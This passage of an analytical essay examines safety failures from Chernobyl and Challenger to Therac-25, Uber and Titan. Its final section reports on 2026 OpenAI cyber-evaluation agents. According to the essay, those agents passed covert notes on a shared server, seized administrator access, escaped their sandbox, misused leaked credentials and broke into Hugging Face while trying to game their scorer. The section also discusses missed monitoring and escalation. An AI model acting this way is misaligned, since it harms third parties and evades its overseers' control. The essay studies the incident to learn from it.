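| Deepwater Horizon | Automatic general alarm | Rig managers, according to one witness; at least a year | Crew's sleep and false alarms | It did not cause the blowout, but may have delayed escape |
| Southall | AWS and ATP | A driver isolated AWS the same day; the company left ATP unused | Timetable, cost and training | Yes, almost certainly in the case of ATP |

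In all five cases, somebody with authority had ordered the defeat of a safety device, permitted it or let it continue. Upper Big Branch was the only case in which a court later treated such an order as part of a crime. Most of the other defeats happened under a permit, during a maintenance job or on a standing instruction, so an inspector who looked only for people breaking rules would have missed much of the danger.

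### What inquiries leave out

These five cases cannot show how dangerous it usually is to defeat a safety device, because nobody would have investigated them so thoroughly if nothing had gone wrong. Suppose a plant has ten safety devices, each with a 10% chance of being out of service on any given night. There is a 65% chance that at least one is out. If the plant blows up for an unrelated reason, investigators will probably find a defeated device, and it will look like a cause.

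To measure the added danger, researchers would also need to know how many plants run with defeated devices and have no accident. If 30% of all plants had a defeated device, and so did 30% of the plants that had accidents, the figures would not suggest that defeating devices added to the risk. If the figure among plants with accidents were 60%, plants with a defeated device would be 3.5 times as likely to have an accident as the rest. Even then, bad management could explain the difference by causing both the defeats and the accidents. An inquiry into a single disaster provides none of these figures.

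Accident records also contain traces of earlier occasions when disabling a safety device did no harm. The test programmes at Chernobyl in 1984 and 1985 had called for staff to disconnect the emergency cooling, and neither test ended in disaster. If Williams was right, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon slept for a year without an automatic siren before they needed it. Such a record would have reassured the people in charge, though investigators later read it as a year of negligence.

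Hindsight makes this worse. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who knew how a historical episode had ended rated that ending as more likely than people who didn't know, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. Lawyers can use this effect. After Williams's testimony, the law professor Richard Nagareda told the Wall Street Journal that when a plaintiff can point to something somebody could have done, people tend to assume the accident was preventable. PBS quoted the remark in its report on the alarm.

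In 1986, relying on what Soviet specialists had told them in Vienna, a group of IAEA experts condemned the Chernobyl operators for running the reactor below 700 megawatts. No rule had prohibited this, but such a rule must have sounded believable after the explosion made the danger obvious. The group took years to correct the mistake.

People who supply evidence to an inquiry may want to influence its findings. Abagyan and colleagues drew on material from the institutes responsible for the Chernobyl reactor's design and scientific management, which had reason to prefer an account that blamed the operators. Nuclear Engineering International has pointed out that Western nuclear experts had a reason to welcome that account too, since they were trying to reassure the public that nothing similar could happen in their own countries. Union Carbide, Massey and Transocean each gave an account that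 reduced its own responsibility. A self-interested account may still be correct, as Massey's was about the monitors on the longwall machine, but it needs checking against physical evidence or witnesses with different interests.

Investigators sometimes have little evidence to check an account against. The people closest to an explosion often die in it. One of the main recording programs at Chernobyl stopped three times in the last hour before the explosion, and it never recorded the reactor's power. At Upper Big Branch, the independent inquiry by McAteer and Associates listed officials who had declined to be interviewed.

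Investigators sometimes examine a defeat that hurt nobody. In March 2015, the crew of the steam locomotive Tangmere isolated its AWS near Wootton Bassett, in the west of England, to get round an automatic brake application. This also disabled a newer system that would have braked the train at a red signal. The train then passed a red signal and stopped across a junction, without hitting anything. Investigators carried out a full investigation because the incident had come close to a disaster. If the signal had been green, the crew would probably have finished the journey with both systems off, and no accident report would have mentioned it.

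## Accident inquiries into new technology and its developers

Engineers understood methane, toxic gas and red signals long before the disasters at Upper Big Branch, Bhopal and Southall. Developers of a new machine may instead receive a warning nobody has seen before, about equipment nobody fully understands. This happened with the space shuttle Challenger, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, a self-driving Uber test car and the submersible Titan. In each case, people explained the warning in a way that let them carry on, and the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

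### Challenger

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Each booster consisted of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring was supposed to hold the gas.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to a 1977 test in which pressure inside the booster made the joint open slightly instead of closing. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, did not expect this to cause significant trouble. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster programme, disagreed and called for a redesign. In December 1982 Marshall officially stopped counting the secondary ring as a dependable backup. The following March, less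 than a week before the next flight, NASA waived its requirement for a backup. Managers nevertheless kept citing the secondary ring as a reason to accept damage to the primary one.

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. Thiokol and NASA responded by working out how much damage a ring could survive, rather than taking the burn as proof that the joint did not work as designed. By 1984 Thiokol had calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and had found in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, which left a margin of about 5%.

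In April 1985 gas burned 0.171 inches into a primary O-ring in a space shuttle booster, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and damaged the ring behind it. The rings were in a nozzle joint, near the bottom of the booster. The joint that later failed on Challenger was a different type, called a field joint. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center concluded that the primary ring had never sealed, and that technicians had missed this because they had tested the joint for leaks at too low a pressure, so NASA raised the test pressure. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, later pointed out that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, people should have doubted it for the field joint too.

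The leak check caused some of the damage. Technicians pumped air between the two rings, and the air could blow holes in the putty that shielded them from hot gas. When the nozzle joint was checked at 50 pounds per square inch, 12% of flights had damage there, compared with 56% at 100 and 88% at 200. Thiokol and NASA knew about this effect but accepted it because a gentler check might not reveal a ring that didn't seal.

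In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint after the nozzle damage. Under Marshall's definition, this should have stopped launches until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to think it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. He told the commission that a constraint meant presenting the latest damage at each flight review and checking that it was within past experience. This turned the constraint from an interlock that blocked launches into an alarm that someone only had to acknowledge.

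That December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem, although Thiokol's engineers were still trying to solve it. Brian Russell, who had drafted the request, told the commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff recorded the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy called this an error, but as a result the constraint did not come up at Challenger's final review. The senior officials who approved the launch had never heard of the constraint.

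### The night before the launch

The forecast for the morning of the launch was 26°F (−3°C), and Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold rubber rings in the booster would spring back too slowly to seal the joint. A ring had to seal within a fraction of a second. In the engineers' 1985 tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

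Testimony to the Presidential Commission describes that evening's telephone conference in detail. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, the temperature on the coldest previous flight. That flight had also had the worst leak of gas past the rings. George Hardy of Marshall said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April.

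Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend launching.

Lund later explained that Thiokol usually had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Somebody pointed out that gas had also leaked past the rings on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly could not prove that the launch was unsafe, and when asked to quantify the danger, he said he had no data to do it. According to the Presidential Commission, nobody had thought to invite a safety representative.

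The engineers could have made a stronger case from NASA's records. The people on the call compared the temperatures of only the flights with damage and saw no clear pattern. The commission added the flights without damage. Field joints had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters were inspected. One other warm flight's boosters were lost at sea. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 250.

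NASA had raised the pressure of the leak check on the field joints before any of the four cold flights, so temperature was not the only thing that had changed. But even among the 15 flights after the pressure was raised, damage occurred on all four cold flights and only 2 of the 11 warmer ones, a pattern that would arise by chance about 1 time in 90. This is strong evidence that cold was dangerous, although nobody could have used it to predict exactly what would happen at 31°F, the joint temperature the commission gives for Challenger, which was 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

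### Drift or gamble

Diane Vaughan expected to find that NASA's managers had broken rules because of pressure to launch. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules, and that this was how they had come to accept the danger. Her account of the normalisation of deviance describes a cycle that the engineers and managers repeated for years:

1. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as a burned O-ring.
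2. They formally acknowledged that the joint was riskier than they had thought.
3. They tested and analysed it, and concluded that the damage would stay within a safe limit.
4. Managers officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew and came back, which seemed to confirm the analysis.

When worse damage appeared, people compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design, which allowed none, so the standard could lapse without anyone deciding to abandon it. Vaughan also blamed a culture in which tight budgets and schedules were normal, and what she called structural secrecy, the way an organisation's divisions and paperwork keep people from seeing the whole problem. In February 1985, for example, Thiokol's analysis of the coldest flight filled 18 pages at one review, but NASA's top officials received only a single chart that did not mention temperature.

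The rival reading is that managers knew the danger and gambled. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its advice to accommodate a major customer. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the repeated flights to Russian roulette. Managers had received blunt warnings. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Lund that the same failure in a field joint could kill people. That October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, began a report with the word "HELP!", and he came to believe that the company should stop shipping boosters until it had fixed the joint. At about 11:30 on the night before the launch, Mulloy spoke to the manager of the shuttle programme about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the argument about the O-rings.

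A gambler has to know that the odds are bad, however, and there is less evidence that NASA's managers did. Mulloy had imposed the launch constraint himself. NASA had called off a launch because of crosswinds only the day before, so its managers did stop for dangers they recognised. In an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The flight record was too short to show which estimate was right. If the true risk was 1 in 100, there was still a 79% chance that the first 24 flights would all return safely.

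Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than the gambling theory does. It is less convincing about the last night, when managers heard an explicit recommendation to wait and treated the lack of proof that the joint would fail as a reason to launch. They may have believed the joint would hold, but they had made it nearly impossible for anybody to change their minds. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, summarises the commission's view that managers "had known (or should have known)" about the hazard, a phrase that fits both explanations.

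The difference affects the remedy. The threat of punishment may deter a manager who knowingly gambles, but it will do little to stop one who believes the damage is normal. That manager needs to hear from someone outside the group who still remembers the original standard.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the standard account. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, so little is known about how AECL developed and checked the software.

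The machine could treat a patient with an electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. If the strong beam fired while the turntable was in the wrong position, it could hit the patient with nothing to weaken or spread it.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that prevented this. AECL left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of it adapted from its older machines. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the first safety analysis did not cover the software. After the accidents, a physicist found that the Therac-20 contained one of the same programming errors. On that machine it had only blown fuses, because the interlocks stopped the beam. The interlocks were much of the reason for the older machines' good record, which had seemed to show that the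 software was safe.

*The Operator Interface* describes two ways the Therac-25 stopped when something went wrong. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a "treatment pause", the operator could press the P key, for "proceed", up to five times before the machine required a full reset. Often the screen showed only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the manual did not explain the numbers. On some days one clinic's machine had about 40 malfunctions of a kind that staff attributed to underdoses. At that rate an operator would clear 10,000 pauses in 250 working days, nearly all of them harmless.

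In July 1985 a radiation therapy machine in Hamilton, Ontario, paused during a treatment and displayed that the patient had received no dose. The operator pressed P to resume, and the same thing happened repeatedly until the machine suspended treatment after the fifth pause. AECL later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment. This is reset and resume in its simplest form, but the operator had become used to resuming after thousands of harmless pauses, and the display was misleading.

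AECL had more time but responded in much the same way. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position, changed the design, and announced that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. AECL also told regulators that it could not be sure what had caused the accident, which means the engineers' figure could apply only to the fault they suspected.

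AECL modified the machine at Yakima, Washington, that September. In December a patient there developed a striped red burn after treatment. Leveson and Turner recount that her treatment continued. When the hospital asked about the burn, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused it.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine paused, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated a dose much too low. The operator pressed P to resume treatment, and the beam hit the patient a second time. AECL's engineers again could not reproduce the fault and suggested that the patient might have received an electric shock. The hospital had the machine checked for electrical faults, found none and put it back into use. Four days later, Malfunction 54 appeared during another patient's treatment, and both patients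 eventually died.

This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 whenever they wanted. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction that the operator typed during that time. An experienced operator typed fast enough to trigger the fault, so somebody testing the machine slowly and carefully would not find it. As an immediate remedy, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the key used for such corrections and cover the switch with electrical tape.

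The tape did not protect against errors that nobody had found. In January 1987 another patient at Yakima received a fatal overdose because of a different fault. The software skipped a check of the turntable whenever a counter read zero, and the counter returned to zero after every 256 steps. AECL eventually added hardware protection that did not depend on finding every software error.

### Uber's test car

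On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on the crash in 2019.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, plenty of time to stop. But the software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

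Even then the car did not brake. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make it brake or swerve violently, so they had added a one-second delay, called action suppression, during which the software checked the hazard and the human operator could take over. If braking could no longer prevent a crash after the delay, the car was designed to sound an alert and slow down gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

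The delay made a large difference. If the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour and had braked at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, as soon as the software identified the emergency, it would have hit her at about 15 miles per hour, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force. People usually survive a collision at that speed.

Uber's engineers had a real reason to delay braking for a second, since a car that brakes for nothing may be hit from behind. The delay might have been a legitimate override if something else had protected pedestrians during that second. But Uber had switched off the emergency braking installed by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, partly because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. In simulations after the crash, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

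The operator was the remaining safeguard. In late 2017 Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. It saw the second person's job mainly as recording data, but a colleague in the next seat also makes it harder to look away from the road. Rafaela Vasquez, who was alone in the car that night, spent much of the trip looking at a phone. Uber's cameras could have revealed such behaviour, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

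The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate safety culture. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez, the operator, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Uber had other warnings. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving group, had emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash. Miller wrote that the test cars were routinely having accidents and called for two operators in each car. The group was also under pressure to make progress. According to The New York Times, Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to drive 13 miles without a human intervening, while cars from its rival Waymo averaged about 5,600 miles in tests in California. Staff were preparing to demonstrate the car to Uber's new chief executive, who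 presumably would have preferred a smooth ride, but this does not prove that anyone chose the one-second delay for that reason.

After the crash, Uber removed the delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second person back in the car. It could have brought back the second person at any time for the cost of another salary.

### Titan

OceanGate, an American company, took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres below the surface, in a submersible called Titan. The middle section of Titan's hull was a carbon fibre cylinder, whereas submersibles for such depths usually have hulls of steel or titanium. On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded, killing all five people on board, including the pilot, OceanGate's chief executive Stockton Rush.

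OceanGate did not know how many dives the hull could survive and relied on sensors to show when it was wearing out. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) describes acoustic sensors that counted the sounds of tiny cracks forming and strain gauges that measured how the hull deformed under pressure. Thirty cracking sounds in one dive would produce a yellow warning. Fifty would produce a red one, at which point the pilot was supposed to abandon the dive.

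OceanGate had some evidence that sensors could warn of a hull failure. In 2020 it had stopped a pressure test on a one-third scale model because the readings made it clear that the model was about to fail. But the company then changed the manufacturing process and never tested a hull of the new type to destruction. Its warning limits came from older hulls and models, which might crack differently. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* emphasises that the company also did not know whether the pilot would have time to surface after a warning. The Jerusalem Post, in its account of the US Coast Guard's investigation, reported that Rush had set all the alert limits and refused an audible alarm.

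David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, had objected long before this. In January 2018 he sent Rush and other directors an inspection report that described visible gaps between the layers of carbon fibre. OceanGate dismissed him that month. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, but dropped the complaint after the company sued him.

His report concerned Titan's first hull, which never carried anyone to the Titanic. In June 2019 an employee found a crack in it. The director of engineering told Rush that the hull was no longer usable and refused to approve that summer's expedition. He lost his job soon afterwards, but OceanGate cancelled the expedition, tested the hull further and scrapped it. The company could therefore stop when it could see the damage, even though stopping meant losing two seasons of Titanic expeditions.

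The damage to the second hull was harder to see. On 15 July 2022, as Titan was coming up from its 80th dive, people inside it and in a nearby boat heard a loud bang. Staff and passengers were told that the hull had shifted in its metal frame. Rush looked at the sensor data and told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." Titan made three more dives that month without incident, two of them to the Titanic. This was very weak evidence that the hull was sound, because a hull with a one-in-three chance of imploding on each deep dive would survive two of them 44% of the time.

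The sensors had recorded the damage. OceanGate graphed strain against time, which made it hard to compare one dive with another. The NTSB plotted the same readings against depth, which is close to the standard way of testing how a material responds to a load. Up to the 80th dive, the readings formed a straight line. On the next three dives, the line from some gauges curved near the surface. Good Morning America's *NTSB engineer says Titan submersible's carbon-fiber hull showed 'anomalies'* reported that four of the eight gauges had changed in this way.

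The curve suggested that layers of the hull had separated. Near the surface, these layers responded differently to the water pressure, but at greater depths the pressure squeezed them together and they behaved almost like an intact hull. The acoustic readings never reached the alarm's limits on these dives. The NTSB concluded that OceanGate should have taken Titan out of service immediately. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the failure to the lack of a mature theory of carbon fibre hulls, but an ordinary graph would have been enough to show that something had changed.

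It would not have shown how long the hull would last. The NTSB thought that Titan must have been damaged further after its 82nd dive, since it had reached the Titanic twice after the bang, but could not identify the cause. OceanGate had left Titan outdoors in freezing weather that winter and then towed it about 2,900 miles across the ocean instead of carrying it on a ship. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada put more weight on damage that built up with every dive. The data from the last dive did not survive, so this disagreement may never be resolved.

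The American inquiries also differed in emphasis. *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025) reports that the Coast Guard singled out Rush as a major reason for the disaster. The NTSB concentrated on OceanGate's engineering and on weak regulation. Sea Technology's *USCG Report* quotes Jason Neubauer, who chaired the Coast Guard's inquiry, as saying that the deaths were preventable. OceanGate could have stopped diving after the bang, so his judgement does not depend on what finally broke the hull.

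### What each team needed to know

| Case | Warning | How people explained it | What they needed to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Burned O-rings, with the worst leak on the coldest flight | The damage was within tested limits, and there was a second ring | Cold made the rings seal too slowly, and the second ring might not work |
| Therac-25 | Error messages, and patients with burns | Minor faults, a bad switch or an electric shock | The software could fire the wrong beam and report a low dose |
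| Uber | Frequent minor accidents, and a manager's email | Test cars had faults, and the operator would take over | How often the operator looked away, and what a one-second delay could do |
| Titan | A loud bang and a change in strain | The hull had moved in its frame | Layers had separated, and nobody knew how such a hull would fail |

NASA, Uber and OceanGate could each have learned a great deal in a few days by examining records they already had. NASA had the temperatures of its earlier flights, Uber had the recordings of its operators and OceanGate had the strain readings. AECL had a harder task, because the error message "Malfunction 54" did not identify a specific fault, and its engineers could find the fault only by using the machine as a skilled operator did.

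The investigators had the benefit of hindsight. They knew which joint had leaked and which dive had ended with a bang, so they knew which graph to draw. Boisjoly suspected the right cause before the launch, but he had no good answer when somebody mentioned the leak at 75°F.

Even so, some engineers were ready to stop without a full explanation. Thiokol's engineers objected to launching the shuttle at 31°F because it had never flown below 53°F, though they did not claim to know that the O-rings would fail. OceanGate's first director of engineering refused to use a cracked hull, a decision that did not require a theory of carbon fibre.

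AECL let its machines go back into use after treating a plausible cause as confirmed. Engineers have better grounds for restarting if they can reproduce the fault and show that their repair prevents it, which became possible for Malfunction 54 once Hager could trigger it at will. They also have better grounds if they add protection that works whatever the cause, such as hardware interlocks that still work when software fails. OceanGate had done neither when Titan dived again four days after the bang, and OpenAI faced the same choice when it restarted its evaluations in 2026.

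## How OpenAI responded to warnings from its own models in 2026

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests, two days after discovering that AI agents had taken control of one of its internal servers. Its engineers had repaired the flaw the agents had used, but over the next week agents in the restarted tests found other flaws, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had seen agents doing similar things in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The fullest record of these warnings is OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, so most of what outsiders know about the company's decisions comes from the company.

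### Notes left on a server

The agents worked in sandboxes. In many tasks the sandboxes were supposed to keep them off the open internet, and in most tasks to keep them apart from one another. But the agents could download software from an internal server running Artifactory, and many shared one login. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a file it didn't have left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server.

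Around that date, an internal team noticed an agent using the board, as well as other cases of agents going online without permission. OpenAI has not said which team this was, what the team concluded or whom it told.

A month later, agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. On the evening of 26 June they gained administrator rights over the server and created accounts for themselves. The next day a security tool alerted staff that something was probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

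OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons. They may have thought the test was working as intended, since ExploitGym asks agents to attack software and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. Most security alerts from such a test are probably harmless. But the agents were supposed to work alone, and the responders could see that they were not.

### The repair and the restart

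Late on 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked the server out, and an alert followed the next day. This time the responders found an unauthorised account and signs that somebody had administrator control. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' login, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer. A rebuilt server was running early on 6 July. This would have been a quick and competent response to an ordinary break-in.

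Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders in charge of the response did not know the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, later wrote in a post quoted by WIRED that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". Yet the responders of 27 June had identified the board eight days before the second alert.

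The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. An agent reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. By that afternoon, agents had set up another message board. Many of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. The engineers had cleared the notes from the server, but the model could still have learned to look for somewhere to leave notes.

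This was partly a case of reset and resume. OpenAI had found out how the agents took over the server and closed that route, but it had not asked why agents meant to work separately were cooperating to get out, or shown that they would not try again.

### The attack and its discovery

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, later examined the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

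Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they expected, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

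Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had not noticed the attack when Hugging Face ended it by cutting off the agents' access.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without naming a culprit. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a security tool detected unusual activity on OpenAI's own network, where agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, and Hugging Face recognised some of them. OpenAI announced the following day that it was responsible.

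| Warning | Who knew | What more they could have found | What stopping would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | Notes dating from 12 May, and agents using other people's logins on Hugging Face | Probably a break in training research models |
| 27 June | On-call responders | Agents had controlled the server since the previous evening | A delay to one evaluation |
| 5 July | Security staff and their leaders | Colleagues had already seen the board twice | More delay to evaluations that the outage had already interrupted |
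| 8–13 July | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed | Agents were discussing the attack openly in their chains of thought | A delay to the restarted evaluations |
| 19 July | Security staff, then the whole leadership | The link to Hugging Face, which they found within a day | Weeks of lost training and research |

The logins in the first row date from 26 May, when agents in an unrelated experiment found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this with the July attack, but anyone who had read those logs at the time would have seen agents using strangers' credentials on Hugging Face 46 days before agents ran their first command on its servers.

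OpenAI has published no estimate of what an earlier stop would have cost. The outage interrupted the cyber evaluations for about two days anyway, and a two-day stop on 27 June would presumably have cost about the same. Suppose it had cost $1 million and the responders had put the chance of a serious break-out at only 5%. Under the stopping rule, they should have stopped if a break-out would have caused more than $20 million in harm. OpenAI later gave up two weeks of training on its newest models, which alone may well have cost more than $20 million.

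However, a pause on 27 June might have changed nothing. The company did stop for two days in July, but it misunderstood the problem and restarted. An earlier pause would have helped only if somebody had used it to find out what the agents were doing.

### Why the warnings did not stop the tests

OpenAI's main explanation is that warnings did not reach the right people. The team that saw the board in May, the on-call staff in June and the leaders in July each had only some of the information. Vaughan described a similar pattern at NASA. OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on how serious this was. The technical report says that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they should have.

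Poor escalation explains the July repair well, but it is a less convincing explanation for 27 June, because the staff who handled that alert knew about the board, misjudged what it meant, and advised against stopping. WIRED also found it unclear why employees who knew about the board did not tell Stuckey and the other executives responsible for security. When asked, a company spokesperson repeated that the signals could have led to an earlier response.

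A second weakness was that OpenAI had not applied its chain-of-thought monitors to these evaluations, though it already used them on many training runs and on most internal use of its coding agents. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often stated their plans plainly. One continued after reasoning that it was attacking a third party with a leaked token, "potentially outside intended scope".

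OpenAI made this claim with the benefit of hindsight, though, because it had already used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour. It also did not say how many false alarms the system would have raised over the same period. The monitor would have given a day or so of warning, but staff had already received signals 46, 14 and 6 days before the breach, so a lack of warning was not the main problem.

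Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, was less forgiving. In Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), he called reading agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" and wondered why leading AI companies did not do it. But reading logs closely is expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in computing credits to investigate about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each. The July tests launched tens of thousands of agents, and a similar study of 20,000 transcripts would cost about $6 million at $300 each. A monitor that only looked for signs of trouble should cost much less per transcript.

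The missing monitors also affect whether OpenAI was right to run the tests with safeguards off. Turning the safeguards off was a legitimate override as long as the sandbox protected everybody else. By 5 July the company knew that agents in the same evaluation had broken through part of that protection. It was therefore relying on a repaired sandbox when it restarted the tests with the safeguards still off and no monitor reading the agents' reasoning.

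This looked safer than it was because the July responders treated the problem as a software flaw and repaired it. Stuckey wrote that their working theory that day was "wildly different from what we know now". AECL had made a similar mistake when it redesigned the Therac-25's switch. OpenAI's engineers had better evidence for their diagnosis, since the flaw was real and agents had used it, but the agents could still look for another flaw.

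### The pressure to release

The strongest evidence of production pressure comes from a New York Times article, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). According to the article, two employees told top executives by email, months before the attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

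The employees had identified the gap that OpenAI later acknowledged. The newspaper had seen messages from the time, which are harder to distort than memories. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously, has internal channels for reporting concerns and has slowed some of its AI development, according to a Chinese account of the story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026).

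The emails do not show that a release date influenced the decisions of 27 June or 7 July, and the on-call staff may never have heard of the emails. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, which had no launch date because OpenAI did not intend to release it. Only about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. A deadline for GPT-5.6 could still have hurried the testing programme as a whole.

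Other staff have made broader complaints. In November, The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* reported that employees of both companies accused their managers of putting the race ahead of safety. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn say it punished them for speaking out or for working with outsiders, which the company denies. These accounts make it more believable that staff were under pressure in general, but none of them shows what the people on call were thinking in June.

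The public evidence therefore best supports a mix of poor communication and mistaken diagnosis, made worse by the lack of monitoring. Pressure to release may explain why the monitoring was missing, but it is unknown whether it also explains why nobody stopped the evaluation. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the on-call staff's notes.

### What the outside investigators could ask

Wijk and colleagues established a great deal about why the agents attacked Hugging Face but very little about why people had let the tests continue, because their agreement with OpenAI was limited to seven questions about the agents' behaviour. It left out the quality of the company's safeguards, its response and its planned repairs. It covered only 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning in May and the discovery on 19 July. Nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

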